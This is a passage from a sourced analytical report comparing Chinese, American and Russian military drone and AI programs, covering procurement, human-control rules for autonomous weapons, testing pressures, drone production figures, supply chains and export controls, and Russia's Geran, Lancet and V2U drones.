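Chinese researchers publish a lot on air combat and swarms. In 2023, a team at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center described a real dogfight between two small drones, one flown by AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the human pilot had only a video feed and could not feel the aircraft move, which made the contest easier for the software. The United States did similar work with larger aircraft that year, when AI software flew the X-62A, a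 modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Papers like these show what a laboratory can do under favorable conditions, but they are weak evidence of what the PLA has put into its aircraft, and the most sensitive work probably never appears in a journal.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement documents are more useful than broadcasts, because the PLA writes them to buy things, not to impress foreigners. *China's Military AI Wish List* (CSET, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published openly between January 2023 and December 2024. In each one, the PLA describes what it needs and invites companies to bid.

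Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul drew on this research in their March 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *China's AI Arsenal*. They argue that the PLA has gone beyond slogans about "intelligentized warfare" and is turning its AI plans into real capabilities, including unmanned systems, command and targeting. According to an AI-assisted summary by Shimabukuro (2026), the evidence consists of more than 9,000 AI-related requests and nearly 3,000 contract awards.

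The documents are good evidence that the PLA wants military AI and is spending money on it in many areas at once, but much weaker evidence that the resulting systems work. A unit that requests a product usually doesn't have it yet, and a company that wins a contract may deliver late or supply something that performs badly. The totals also cover every kind of military AI, so they are not a count of drone projects.

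Public tenders presumably leave out secret programs, which most likely include the software for China's most advanced combat drones. The documents also end eight months before the Beijing parade. The documents could therefore make the PLA look either more or less capable than it is now.

Probasco's expertise makes the newspaper's April 2026 report more credible, but Probasco also contributed to this essay, so the two are not completely separate confirmations of a strong Chinese program.

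### Doubts about a Chinese lead in swarms

Some of the best evidence against a Chinese lead comes from Chinese military experts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), an earlier CSET study by Bresnick, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, weak sensors and inadequate testing, all of which would hamper a swarm. The articles are older than most of the procurement documents, though, and the PLA may since have fixed some of these problems by buying better technology. Chinese experts may also exaggerate their country's weaknesses to win funding, just as American officials might exaggerate a gap.

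The chip shortage is a less convincing reason for doubt. American export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since 2022, which makes it harder to train very large models or run huge numbers of simulated battles. But a small drone needs only a cheap, efficient processor that can recognise objects and track neighbouring drones, and China has plenty of those. The shortage probably matters more for software that directs a whole force.

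China also has little combat data, since it last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Software trained only on data from exercises may do badly when an enemy uses jamming and decoys in unexpected ways. The United States has far more combat experience, but almost none of it involves swarms, and no country has combat data from jets like the CCAs.

The public evidence makes it likely that China has a large and serious swarm program. It does not show that Chinese swarms work better than American ones, and it has very little bearing on whether one stealthy drone can fight alongside a J-20.

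### The rules on human control

American policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the Congressional Research Service corrects news reports that say it does. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that can be interpreted broadly.

A weapon is semi-autonomous if a human operator selects its targets and autonomous if it selects them itself. The operator may select one aircraft or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy fighters, but naming a general type of target does not count. A CCA therefore acts as a semi-autonomous weapon if the pilot tells it to attack four fighters already on the screen, and as an autonomous one if the pilot tells it to attack any fighter of that model it comes across.

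An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the weapon has gone through realistic tests against an enemy who fights back. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets can require a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews, but they still have to pass tests and a legal review.

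China would ban a much narrower set of weapons. Under its 2022 working paper, the ban would cover a weapon only if it is lethal, is fully autonomous with no possibility of human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, has indiscriminate effects, and evolves beyond human control. Weapons that don't meet all five criteria need only "appropriate" human involvement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that this suits Beijing very well, because it can insist that weapons stay "always under human control" while leaving nearly everything it is developing outside the ban.

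The table applies both sets of rules to four imaginary drones.

| What the drone can do | Under the US directive | Under China's stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the aircraft a pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Allowed |
| Shoot down missiles fired at it, with an operator able to intervene | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Allowed |
| Attack any fighter of one type in an area, unless the pilot calls it back | Autonomous; senior review needed twice | Not banned, because a human can stop it |
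| Attack whatever it judges hostile, with no way to call it back | Senior review needed twice; officials would have strong grounds to refuse | Banned only if its effects are also indiscriminate and it evolves beyond control |

Neither country bans the third drone, the one that jamming makes most attractive. The main difference is that the United States has published a procedure for approving it. China has a treaty obligation to review the legality of new weapons but reveals very little about how it does so. Outsiders can therefore examine the American rules far more easily than the Chinese ones, although they usually cannot tell whether the Pentagon has followed them in a particular case.

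The American rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 version as current on 23 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new one since. CSIS wants the update to cover software that picks targets for other weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. This could matter for CCAs. In the July test the YFQ-44A received its target from elsewhere, and if software had chosen that target, a rule that covered only the aircraft would not have applied to the most important decision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller change that tightens the existing definitions.

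An international treaty is unlikely to settle the matter soon. China supports a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", and it abstained in November 2025 when 156 countries backed a UN resolution calling for urgent progress. The United States and Russia voted against it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at a conference in Geneva a year later, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The 128 countries involved will instead keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

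### Whether racing shortens the testing

Critics worry that the rush to catch up with China will put software into service before anyone has tested it properly. A week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update to the directive. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new rules compressed testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon had also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational test office, which is supposed to check whether such weapons work in realistic conditions.

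Testing would be under pressure even without a race. Wood and Hamilton note that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than building its next version, so a careful reviewer may approve software that is already out of date. They propose placing legal and military advisers inside companies to review software as it is developed. That could save time without cutting tests, though advisers who work closely with a company may become less willing to criticise its product.

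Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" in the June memorandum, so the alarm over it looks somewhat premature. He also thought it sensible to update the directive as the technology changes. The new directive will show much more clearly whether the Pentagon has weakened its tests.

Defenders of faster development have another answer, which is that a person still authorises each attack. A Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. For Increment 1 this is a fair description of the plan. As a description of the directive it is too strong, because the directive provides for weapons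 that select and attack targets without further human input. (The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was partly about keeping that option open.)

Human approval is an effective safeguard only if the person has good information and enough time. Two jets 60 km apart, flying towards each other at 300 m/s each, will meet in 100 seconds. If four drones each send a pilot two proposals in that time, the pilot has about 12 seconds to judge each one while also flying a fighter. The pilot cannot see a target 60 km away, so they are mostly judging the software's description of it.

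Soldiers approved a machine's mistake in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired. A British inquiry found that their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Human approval therefore makes good testing more important, because a pilot who has 12 seconds needs to know how often the software is wrong and in what circumstances.

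The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill, which it finished on 10 June, would help with this. According to the Arms Control Association, it would turn the existing review process into law and require weapons to keep records of how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, which would give testers data on how often an operator approved an attack that the software had got wrong. Neither country has published such data so far.

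## How many drones each country can build

China makes small drones at about 50 times the American rate, by rough estimates. Those estimates are almost no help in comparing unmanned combat aircraft. While the April 2026 report's point about Chinese manufacturing is easy to support for quadcopters, it is hard to check for jets because neither country publishes a full count of its unmanned combat aircraft.

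### The estimates and who made them

Bloomberg reported on 31 October 2026 that the Pentagon buys drones by the thousand while Chinese and Russian manufacturers make them by the million, according to Kommersant's *Bloomberg: США хотят догнать Россию и Китай в выпуске дешевых дронов* (2026). Other outlets repeated this contrast most often, but it makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is because it compares one customer's purchases with the output of whole industries. A fairer comparison would use the number of drones the PLA buys, which China does not publish.

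The feature also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, the company's research arm, which thinks China could quickly raise production to 500,000 drones a month.

Chinese government statistics allow a rough check. China exported 2.42 million drones in the first half of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, according to customs data in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese drone exports take off in Southeast Asia, other emerging markets*. At that pace it would export about 4.8 million in the full year. The best clue to domestic sales is the number of drones registered with the civil aviation authority, which grew by 51% in 2025, or about 1.1 million, to nearly 3.29 million, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026). Together, these figures suggest that China makes roughly 6 million complete drones a year.

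This estimate is probably too low. It leaves out drones that replace crashed ones, since they do not enlarge the fleet, as well as drones that owners never register, parts that China sells to drone makers abroad, and presumably the PLA's own drones. The estimate happens to equal Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 500,000 a month, but Bloomberg was writing about cheap military drones, while most of the drones in the official statistics are civilian.

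Xinhua's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-2025* (2026) reports that 1,081 companies had registered more than 5.29 million units by the end of 2025. This official figure is a running total, not one year's output.

The American figures are less reliable. The usual starting point is an estimate of fewer than 100,000 drones a year, civilian and military combined, which a spokesman for the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade association, gave to Stockman in July 2025 for *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any*. That is a round upper limit, not a tally. The association's counts of American drone makers also raise doubts. It counted about 500 in Stockman's article, but a month later, in RFE/RL's *Pentagon Faces 'Wake-Up Call' To Meet Drone Innovation Highlighted In Ukraine War*, it counted 235 companies actively marketing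 aerial drones and 40 more developing prototypes.

There does not seem to be a newer national total, but there are better counts for parts of the industry. The Pentagon's public order tracker showed that 13,440 of the 22,320 small attack drones ordered in the first round of Drone Dominance had been delivered by 25 August 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). That is about 2,400 a month from 11 companies. The figure may be too generous, because the Pentagon had not yet formally accepted any drones from three of those companies. In Utah, the start-up Vector was making about 1,000 drones a month in spring, its founder told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

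If the 2025 estimate was about right, these additions put American output in 2026 a little above 100,000 drones, but that is a guess and could easily be off by half.

| Figure | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 a year, mid-2025 | US trade association | All American drones; a rough upper limit |
| 13,440 from March to August 2026 | Pentagon order tracker | Small attack drones delivered to one program |
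| About 1,000 a month, spring 2026 | Vector | One factory in Utah |
| 2.42 million, first half of 2026 | Chinese customs | Complete drones exported |
| About 1.1 million in 2025 | Calculated from aviation authority data | Growth in China's registered fleet |
| 500,000 a month | Bloomberg Intelligence | What China could quickly reach |

### The commercial industry behind the numbers

China's advantage comes mostly from selling drones to photographers, farmers and hobbyists. DJI, a private company in Shenzhen, sells about 70% of the world's commercial drones, Stockman reports. An industry consultant told Stockman that DJI can make millions of drones a year, a hundred times more than any American company, though DJI does not publish its output. DJI says more than 700,000 of its farming drones were in use worldwide in June 2026, twice as many as three years earlier.

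The cost of making a drone part often falls by a fairly steady percentage each time a factory's total output doubles. As an illustration, if costs fell 20% with each doubling, a company that had made 64 times as many motors as its rival (six doublings) would have costs about 26% of the rival's (0.8⁶). Late entrants therefore struggle to match Chinese prices, even with good engineers and cheap loans.

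Drone parts makers also sell to neighbouring industries. DJI and its Chinese competitor Insta360 accounted for 93% of the 5.88 million handheld smart cameras shipped worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *DJI and Insta360 take 93% of global handheld smart-camera shipments in Q2* (2026). These cameras need lenses, image sensors and small stabilising motors similar to those in drones, so the suppliers can spread their costs over far more products than drones alone.

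American consumers helped build China's drone industry. RFE/RL reports that US imports of Chinese drones peaked in 2023 at more than 800,000, several times what American companies produced. That left American companies heavily dependent on the military, which for years mainly wanted small numbers of large, expensive drones.

DJI says it is not a military company and that it cuts off customers who use its drones in combat, but Ukrainian soldiers armed its Mavic camera drones. If China went to war, it could presumably order DJI to help. China might not need DJI, because first-person-view attack drones are simpler than a good camera drone, and any workshop with enough motors, batteries and circuit boards can assemble them.

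### One drone's parts list

The Archer, made by the California start-up Neros, is a typical first-person-view quadcopter, not much bigger than a dinner plate. It cost about $2,000 in 2025. The Star's *Sky's the limit for drone whizzes* (2025) reports that Major Steven Atkinson of the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab could not find an American drone of this kind below that price until Neros. The company's founders learned to build racing drones as teenagers, using kits and components ordered almost entirely from China. They cannot do that for the Pentagon, because US law bars the military from using drones with Chinese critical components.

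A quadcopter has a camera, a radio and four motors, each turning its own propeller. An electronic speed controller rapidly switches direct current from the battery between three sets of coils in the motor, creating a rotating magnetic field. Permanent magnets in the motor follow the field and spin the propeller. The flight controller, a small computer with motion sensors, adjusts the speed of each motor hundreds of times a second to keep the drone level or tilt it in the direction the operator wants.

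The table combines the shortages that Inside Unmanned Systems lists with the Chinese parts that, according to Kommersant, American makers depend on.

| Part | Number on a quadcopter | Hard to buy outside China? |
|---|---|---|
| Brushless motor | 4 | Yes, in both accounts |
| Battery | 1 | Yes, in both accounts |
| Electronic speed controller | 4, often on one board | Yes |
| Chips, sensors and navigation | Several | Yes |
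| Propeller | 4 | Yes, according to Kommersant |
| Camera | 1 or more | Probably, since sensors are scarce |
| Frame | 1 | Not listed |
| Radio | 1 or 2 | Not listed, apart from its chips |
| Explosive charge | 1 | Not listed |

Assembling drones is easier than getting enough motors for them. In 2025, 15 workers at Neros assembled about 1,500 Archer quadcopters a month by hand, or 100 each. At that rate, 10,000 workers could assemble a million a month, and that is a small workforce for a country the size of the United States. But a million quadcopters a month would need four million motors a month, and American and allied factories make far fewer.

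Most of these motors use magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Rare earths occur in many countries, but China refines most of them and makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets. A company can therefore buy its motors from an American factory and still depend on China for the magnets or the refined metal in them.

A parts shortage probably caused the late deliveries. Inside Unmanned Systems calls it the "likely culprit", though three of the 11 companies delivered in full while buying in the same tight market. West had warned in written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the first order might strain American component makers and their suppliers, and said that two Pentagon offices would deal with the shortages it exposed. One remedy is an $800 million government loan to Performance Drone Works, an Alabama company, to mass-produce motors, power electronics, vision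 systems and other parts. The loan is more than five times the $150 million the Pentagon set aside for the first round of drones.

### Export controls and import bans

China has used its position in two ways, by restricting finished drones and parts and by restricting the materials that go into them.

The restriction on drones is more direct. Since 5 August 2026, Chinese officials have had to review every export to the United States of drones, key components and related technology on China's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026) describes the review as rigorous and case by case. The review allows Beijing to delay or refuse any shipment, but it is not a ban. Wu and Leung (2026) report in *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports*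 that China presented the measure as a response to American restrictions, including one on Chinese drones.

China has suspended some of its controls on materials. It began restricting certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded the rules that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It then suspended the expanded rules as part of a deal with the Trump administration. That suspension also covers lithium battery technology and now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). China has also suspended a near-total ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, along with stricter checks on graphite for batteries. Gallium is used in radar and radio chips, and germanium in infrared lenses. This second suspension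 ends on 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

Both extensions last only about two months, much less than it takes to build a magnet factory. American companies can stay supplied for now, but they can't plan on that continuing. For military drone makers, the controls on materials are probably the greater threat, because the law already bars them from using many of the Chinese components that the August rules cover.

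The main American restrictions come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which can block drones because they contain radios. In December 2025 it barred imports of all new foreign models, then exempted some drones and components made outside China. In July 2026 it extended the exemptions to January 2028 and proposed a ban on some foreign military-grade drones, including ones that can fly in swarms, according to ChinaTechNews' *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). A separate proposal that month would stop nine companies from importing and selling drones and components previously approved by the FCC, though owners could keep flying theirs (sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law*, 2026). DJI is challenging the December ban in court.

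The bans have reduced Chinese sales in the United States without shrinking the Chinese industry. Nikkei Asia reports that Chinese exports to the United States fell by 46% in the six months after the December restrictions, while total exports grew because of demand from countries such as the Philippines, Malaysia and Germany. American makers now have a more protected home market, which should help them in time, but for now they are all competing for the same few non-Chinese motors. The FCC's long exemptions suggest it doesn't expect American factories to replace foreign parts soon.

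### How long a year's output would last

If a country makes Q drones a year and its forces use u drones a day, a year's output lasts Q/u days.

Ukraine publishes no reliable figure for daily drone use, so its production serves as a rough proxy. Ukraine makes about 6 million drones a year, Bondar told the Texas Standard in April 2026, which is about 16,400 a day. It uses most of them fairly soon after making them, although some go into storage, fail inspection or never reach the front. If Ukraine used drones as fast as it makes them, a year of American output, at the 2025 estimate of 100,000, would last about six days.

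| Output | Source of the figure | Days it would last |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | Drone Dominance deliveries to August 2026, as a yearly rate | Less than 2 |
| 100,000 | Upper limit for all American makers in 2025 | 6 |
| 250,000 | All the drones the program plans to buy by the end of 2027 | 15 |
| 6 million | Rough estimate for China | 366 |

The 100,000 drones could run out in less than six days, because they include mapping and inspection drones that nobody would use as weapons, or last longer, because production would rise during a war. Trent Emeneker, a retired Marine pilot who managed autonomy projects for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, thinks the United States would need a million drones a month in a major war. At a million a month, which is twice Ukraine's rate, 100,000 drones would last three days.

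The United States might not fight the way Ukraine does. First-person-view drones typically fly 10 or 20 km, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. These drones would be very useful to soldiers defending a beach in Taiwan but nearly useless to an American air base in Guam or Japan. The United States also has far more aircraft, missiles and artillery than Ukraine, which turned to cheap drones partly because it was short of shells.

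Bondar thought the 300,000 drones the Pentagon planned for the following year were "definitely not enough" but a good first step, since American troops mainly need them now to train and work out tactics. According to Bondar, Ukrainian soldiers say that 80% of a strike's success depends on the operator's skill. Millions of stockpiled drones would be of limited use without people who can fly them, and the designs would soon be out of date.

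### Why this is weak evidence about combat aircraft

A country that makes many small drones cannot necessarily build jets, and Ukraine is the clearest example. It makes perhaps 50 times as many drones as the United States but does not build a modern fighter. The United States became the leader in large armed drones with relatively few aircraft. It agreed to buy 366 Reapers over the life of that program and produced about 270 of the earlier Predator, according to RFE/RL. Those aircraft took decades to build and are fewer than the small drones Vector makes in a month.

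Factories that make small drones have very little in common with those that make fighter jets. A small drone's electric motor has one moving part and costs a few dollars to make in bulk. The turbine blades in a fighter's engine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so makers have to cast them with tiny cooling channels inside. For decades, China bought Russian engines for many of its fighters because its own were not good enough, even as China's DJI came to dominate the drone market. Stealth coatings and fighter radars are similarly specialised, and a company that makes camera drones has no reason to learn to make either.

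CCAs need less demanding engines than fighters do, but that doesn't clearly favour China. The FQ-44A uses a Williams engine from a family that powers small business jets. American companies are very strong in that industry, so here the United States can draw on a large commercial market. China makes small jet engines for missiles and trainers, so engines may not hold back its loyal wingmen either.

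Some combat drones are simple enough that a country making 6 million quadcopters a year could probably build them in very large numbers. One-way attack drones like LUCAS, for example, have a simple propeller engine, a cheap airframe and commercial-grade electronics. Radars need gallium, and jets contain rare-earth magnets in their generators and control systems, so China's control of these materials affects even the F-35. That control could slow American production of combat aircraft, but it isn't evidence that China builds more of its own.

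Large drones are slow to replace. The 366 Reapers were built over about two decades, an average of fewer than 20 a year. At that pace, replacing the 45 or more lost in the war with Iran would take over two years. In a notice to industry, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit called reliance on drones and crewed aircraft costing over $30 million each "unsustainable" against increasingly cheap air defenses, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026). It wants large numbers of drones that can do the Reaper's work but are cheap enough for commanders to lose.

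There is no comparable public figure for China's production of large military drones. Aerospace CH UAV, a listed company that makes some of them, says in its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), that it removed secret information under rules for military companies. Nobody outside China can say with confidence how many GJ-11s exist or how many their factory could make in a year.

More is known about production of crewed fighters. Outside analysts, working from clues such as serial numbers and photographs, mostly estimate that China builds around 100 J-20 stealth fighters a year or somewhat more. Lockheed Martin can build about 156 F-35s a year, many of them for allies. If the J-20 estimates are roughly right, they are much better evidence than DJI's sales that China could build stealthy combat drones in quantity, because a J-20 needs the same kinds of engines, coatings and radars. They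 don't show whether China has decided to build many, or how much fighter production its air force would give up to do so.

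## Russia, combat experience and war games

According to the April 2026 report, officials thought Russia was also ahead in building factories for advanced drones. Strong evidence supports this for one-way attack drones, which Russia makes at two large sites, but Russia has done badly with unmanned combat aircraft.

### The Geran factories

Russia's main one-way attack drone is the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, by Bondar and Nicole Errera, traces its history. Russia first used the drone in Ukraine in September 2022. About two months later, it completed a $1.75 billion deal with Iran to build the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan that Russia had opened in 2006 to attract Western companies. Workers there began by assembling Iranian parts. In 2023, a second factory, in Izhevsk, started making its own version with more Russian and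 Chinese components.

Russia made 2.5 times as many drones of all kinds in 2024 as in 2023, and its production of long-range drones had risen another fivefold by mid-2025, according to Military Times (2025). The newest estimate, based on Ukrainian data and reported in h.ua's digest of Ukrainian press reports, *Росія нарощує завод «Алабуга-Волокно»* (2026), is more than 36,000 Geran-type drones a year, or about 100 a day.

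Alabuga is still expanding, and satellite images show five new production halls, according to Zoria's *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (2026). The German newspaper Bild put the expansion at more than 1,000 hectares, including warehouses and roads, according to NV's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* (2026). Some of the new halls are underground, and a group of Ukrainian image analysts estimates that they cover about 42,000 square metres so far, according to The Moscow Times' *В «Алабуге» строят подземные цеха для производства дронов* (2026). The images are good evidence of construction, but they can't show how many drones the halls will produce.

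A carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029, according to a forecast based on leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia's secret drone math*). The plant is Russia's only maker of the fibre used in the drones' bodies, and it plans to add 500 tonnes a year. Experts think that would be enough for about 28,000 more drones, which implies about 18 kg of fibre in each.

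This is better read as an upper limit than a prediction, because it assumes that all the new fibre goes into drones and that Russia can also get 28,000 more engines. The documents are probably genuine. The Ukrainian government and the US House of Representatives' China committee both vouched for them. Both have reasons to stress the threat, but satellite images from the summer show crews clearing the site and preparing foundations.

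The United States has published no comparable figure. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, would not tell DefenseScoop how many LUCAS drones it had. But there is no public evidence of an American factory making one-way attack drones on anything like Alabuga's scale, so the officials were very probably right about this class of drone.

### How the war changes the drones

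Russia also has the advantage of being able to test each change to the Geran in combat almost immediately. For example, it can test changes to the drone's satellite-navigation antennas against the jamming that Ukraine uses as part of its defense.

A jammer's signal reaches each antenna on a drone at a slightly different moment. The receiver can adjust the signals from its antennas before adding them together, so that the jamming cancels out while the satellite signals, which come from other directions, remain. With n antennas it can cancel jamming from up to n − 1 directions, so four antennas can resist three jammers and 16 can resist 15.

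The first Gerans had four antennas. By January 2025 some had a Chinese unit with eight, and by March there was a version with 16. An earlier Russian eight-antenna unit consisted of two four-antenna modules side by side, and what looks like a leaked Russian technical report attributed a high interception rate to this design. The share of Gerans that Ukraine stopped rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May, but it isn't clear that the Geran ever carried that unit.

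Engineers at Alabuga also test improvised devices. In November 2023 Ukrainians recovered a Geran with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. Analysts thought the modem reported the drone's position, so that if the signal stopped, Russian planners could route later drones around whatever had shot it down. By June 2025 almost every Geran carried a standard version of the device, and newer radios now let operators steer some Gerans by live video.

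CSIS measures this cycle in weeks. That estimate fits the antennas better than the modem, which took more than a year to become standard equipment. But new drones reach the front quickly. On 15 October 2025, Ukraine shot down a drone whose satellite receiver had been installed a week earlier.

Bigger changes take longer and disrupt production. The jet-powered Geran-3 could reach about 480 km/h, twice the speed of the propeller version, but its airframe was too weak for hard manoeuvres at that speed. Russia introduced two stronger designs in 2026, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, and had stopped making the Geran-3 by August. It made fewer attack drones while converting its production lines, so output may have been slow in some months despite an annual rate of 36,000.

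CSIS argues that American manufacturers cannot change a drone already in service this fast, because the Pentagon treats it as a finished product and requires formal approval for modifications. CSIS also concedes that most of these rules are defensible. A badly tested modification can waste a lot of drones, and Russia can accept that more easily because it launches so many.

Russia has also reorganised its forces around drones. In August 2024 its defense ministry set up Rubicon, an elite combat unit and training centre. Rubicon's crews hunt Ukrainian drones and the antennas that control them, then teach their methods to other units along the front. It is now the leading formation of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch that Russia established in 2025. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, considers training more decisive than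 hardware. The United States would therefore need more than new factories to copy what Russia has done.

### The Lancet and the V2U

Russia has put simple AI into several of its attack drones, mostly to keep them on target when Ukraine jams their radio links. The Lancet, which costs about $50,000, is the best known. Its maker, ZALA Aero, says upgrades let it recognise targets in bad weather and aim for a vehicle's weak points. One operator told an interviewer that a feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to inspect energy infrastructure and spot fires.

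People still choose the Lancet's targets. A reconnaissance drone usually finds a target and sends video to a ground station, where operators select it and pass its coordinates and an image to the Lancet. ZALA has said that a Lancet hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way to the target.

The Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that originally cost about $300, does something similar much more cheaply. Once the operator has locked onto a target, the software follows the moving shape in the camera image and finishes the attack even if the radio link fails. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, but a person has already picked the target. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets.

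The V2U, a small propeller drone, is probably the first fully autonomous drone that Russia has used in combat, according to Bondar. Its battery gives it a range of 40 to 60 km, and it carries a warhead of about 3 kg. Ukrainian engineers found an Nvidia computer on board, which reportedly runs a neural network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator.

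The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody was steering these drones after launch. It is weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, because a crew could have loaded a location or a picture of the target beforehand. The computer and its software strengthen the case for autonomous selection, which seems likely.

In the most striking incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This isn't conclusive evidence that they acted autonomously. V2Us that were recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. The idea that the drones recognise one another by wing markings is also an inference, as Bondar says.

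Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected recovered drones, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2U drones a day and training the AI as it did so. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites his estimate.

If the V2U does choose its own targets, Russia fielded such a weapon before the United States partly because it was willing to accept mistakes. It kept using the drone despite civilian casualties. The Pentagon's directive would require two senior reviews and realistic tests for a comparable American weapon, so the fact that the US hasn't fielded one doesn't prove that American engineers couldn't build it.

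### Weak combat aircraft and foreign parts

Russia's record with large combat drones is poor. Its closest equivalent to China's GJ-11 is the S-70 Okhotnik, a stealthy flying wing with a span of about 20 m that first flew in 2019. Russia is publicly known to have built only a few prototypes. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently because operators had lost control of the drone, and the wreckage landed in Ukrainian-held territory.

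The company Kronshtadt makes the Orion, a long-endurance drone that Ukraine has shot down repeatedly. Kronshtadt advertised advanced AI for the Orion, but Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found no sign of the onboard computing such AI would need. In 2021 the company presented the Grom, a jet drone that would fly with crewed aircraft and direct up to ten smaller drones. The Grom was still in development in 2024, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

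Even the successful drones depend on foreign parts. Bondar examined data on 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that American companies had supplied more than half, including 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. Chinese companies supplied less than 9%, but this count covers only computing parts and sensors. China is much more important for other components, including the Geran's jet engines, many of its radios, and the V2U's motors and batteries.

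This dependence has not stopped Russia from increasing production. The American chips are mostly ordinary commercial ones, which are hard to keep out of Russia. China could cut supplies more easily but has chosen not to. The dependence puts Russia's future production at risk but does not reduce its current output.

The table compares Russia with the United States. Russia's figure for small drones is Harici's total for all drones the Russian army received in 2024, most of which were presumably small.

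| Class | Russia | United States | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | More than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024 | Tens of thousands a year for the Pentagon | Russia |
| One-way attack drones | More than 36,000 a year | LUCAS; numbers secret | Russia |
| Small drones that choose their own targets | V2U, probably, in combat | None known in combat | Probably Russia |
| Long-endurance drones | Orion | MQ-9 Reaper | United States |
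| CCAs | Grom, in development in 2024 | Two designs in production | United States |
| Large stealthy combat drones | A few Okhotnik prototypes | None acknowledged | Russia, but only in prototypes |

Russia therefore leads in cheap one-way drones. The officials' phrase "advanced drones" can fairly include a jet-powered Geran that an operator can redirect by video, but it is misleading if it suggests fighter-style jets.

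### The United States against Iran

The United States gained its own recent combat experience in the war with Iran. LUCAS made its combat debut in an operation that targeted command centers, air defenses, airfields, and missile and drone launch sites, according to Defense News (2026). American forces paired LUCAS with Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026). Iran answered with a barrage of Shaheds against the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain.

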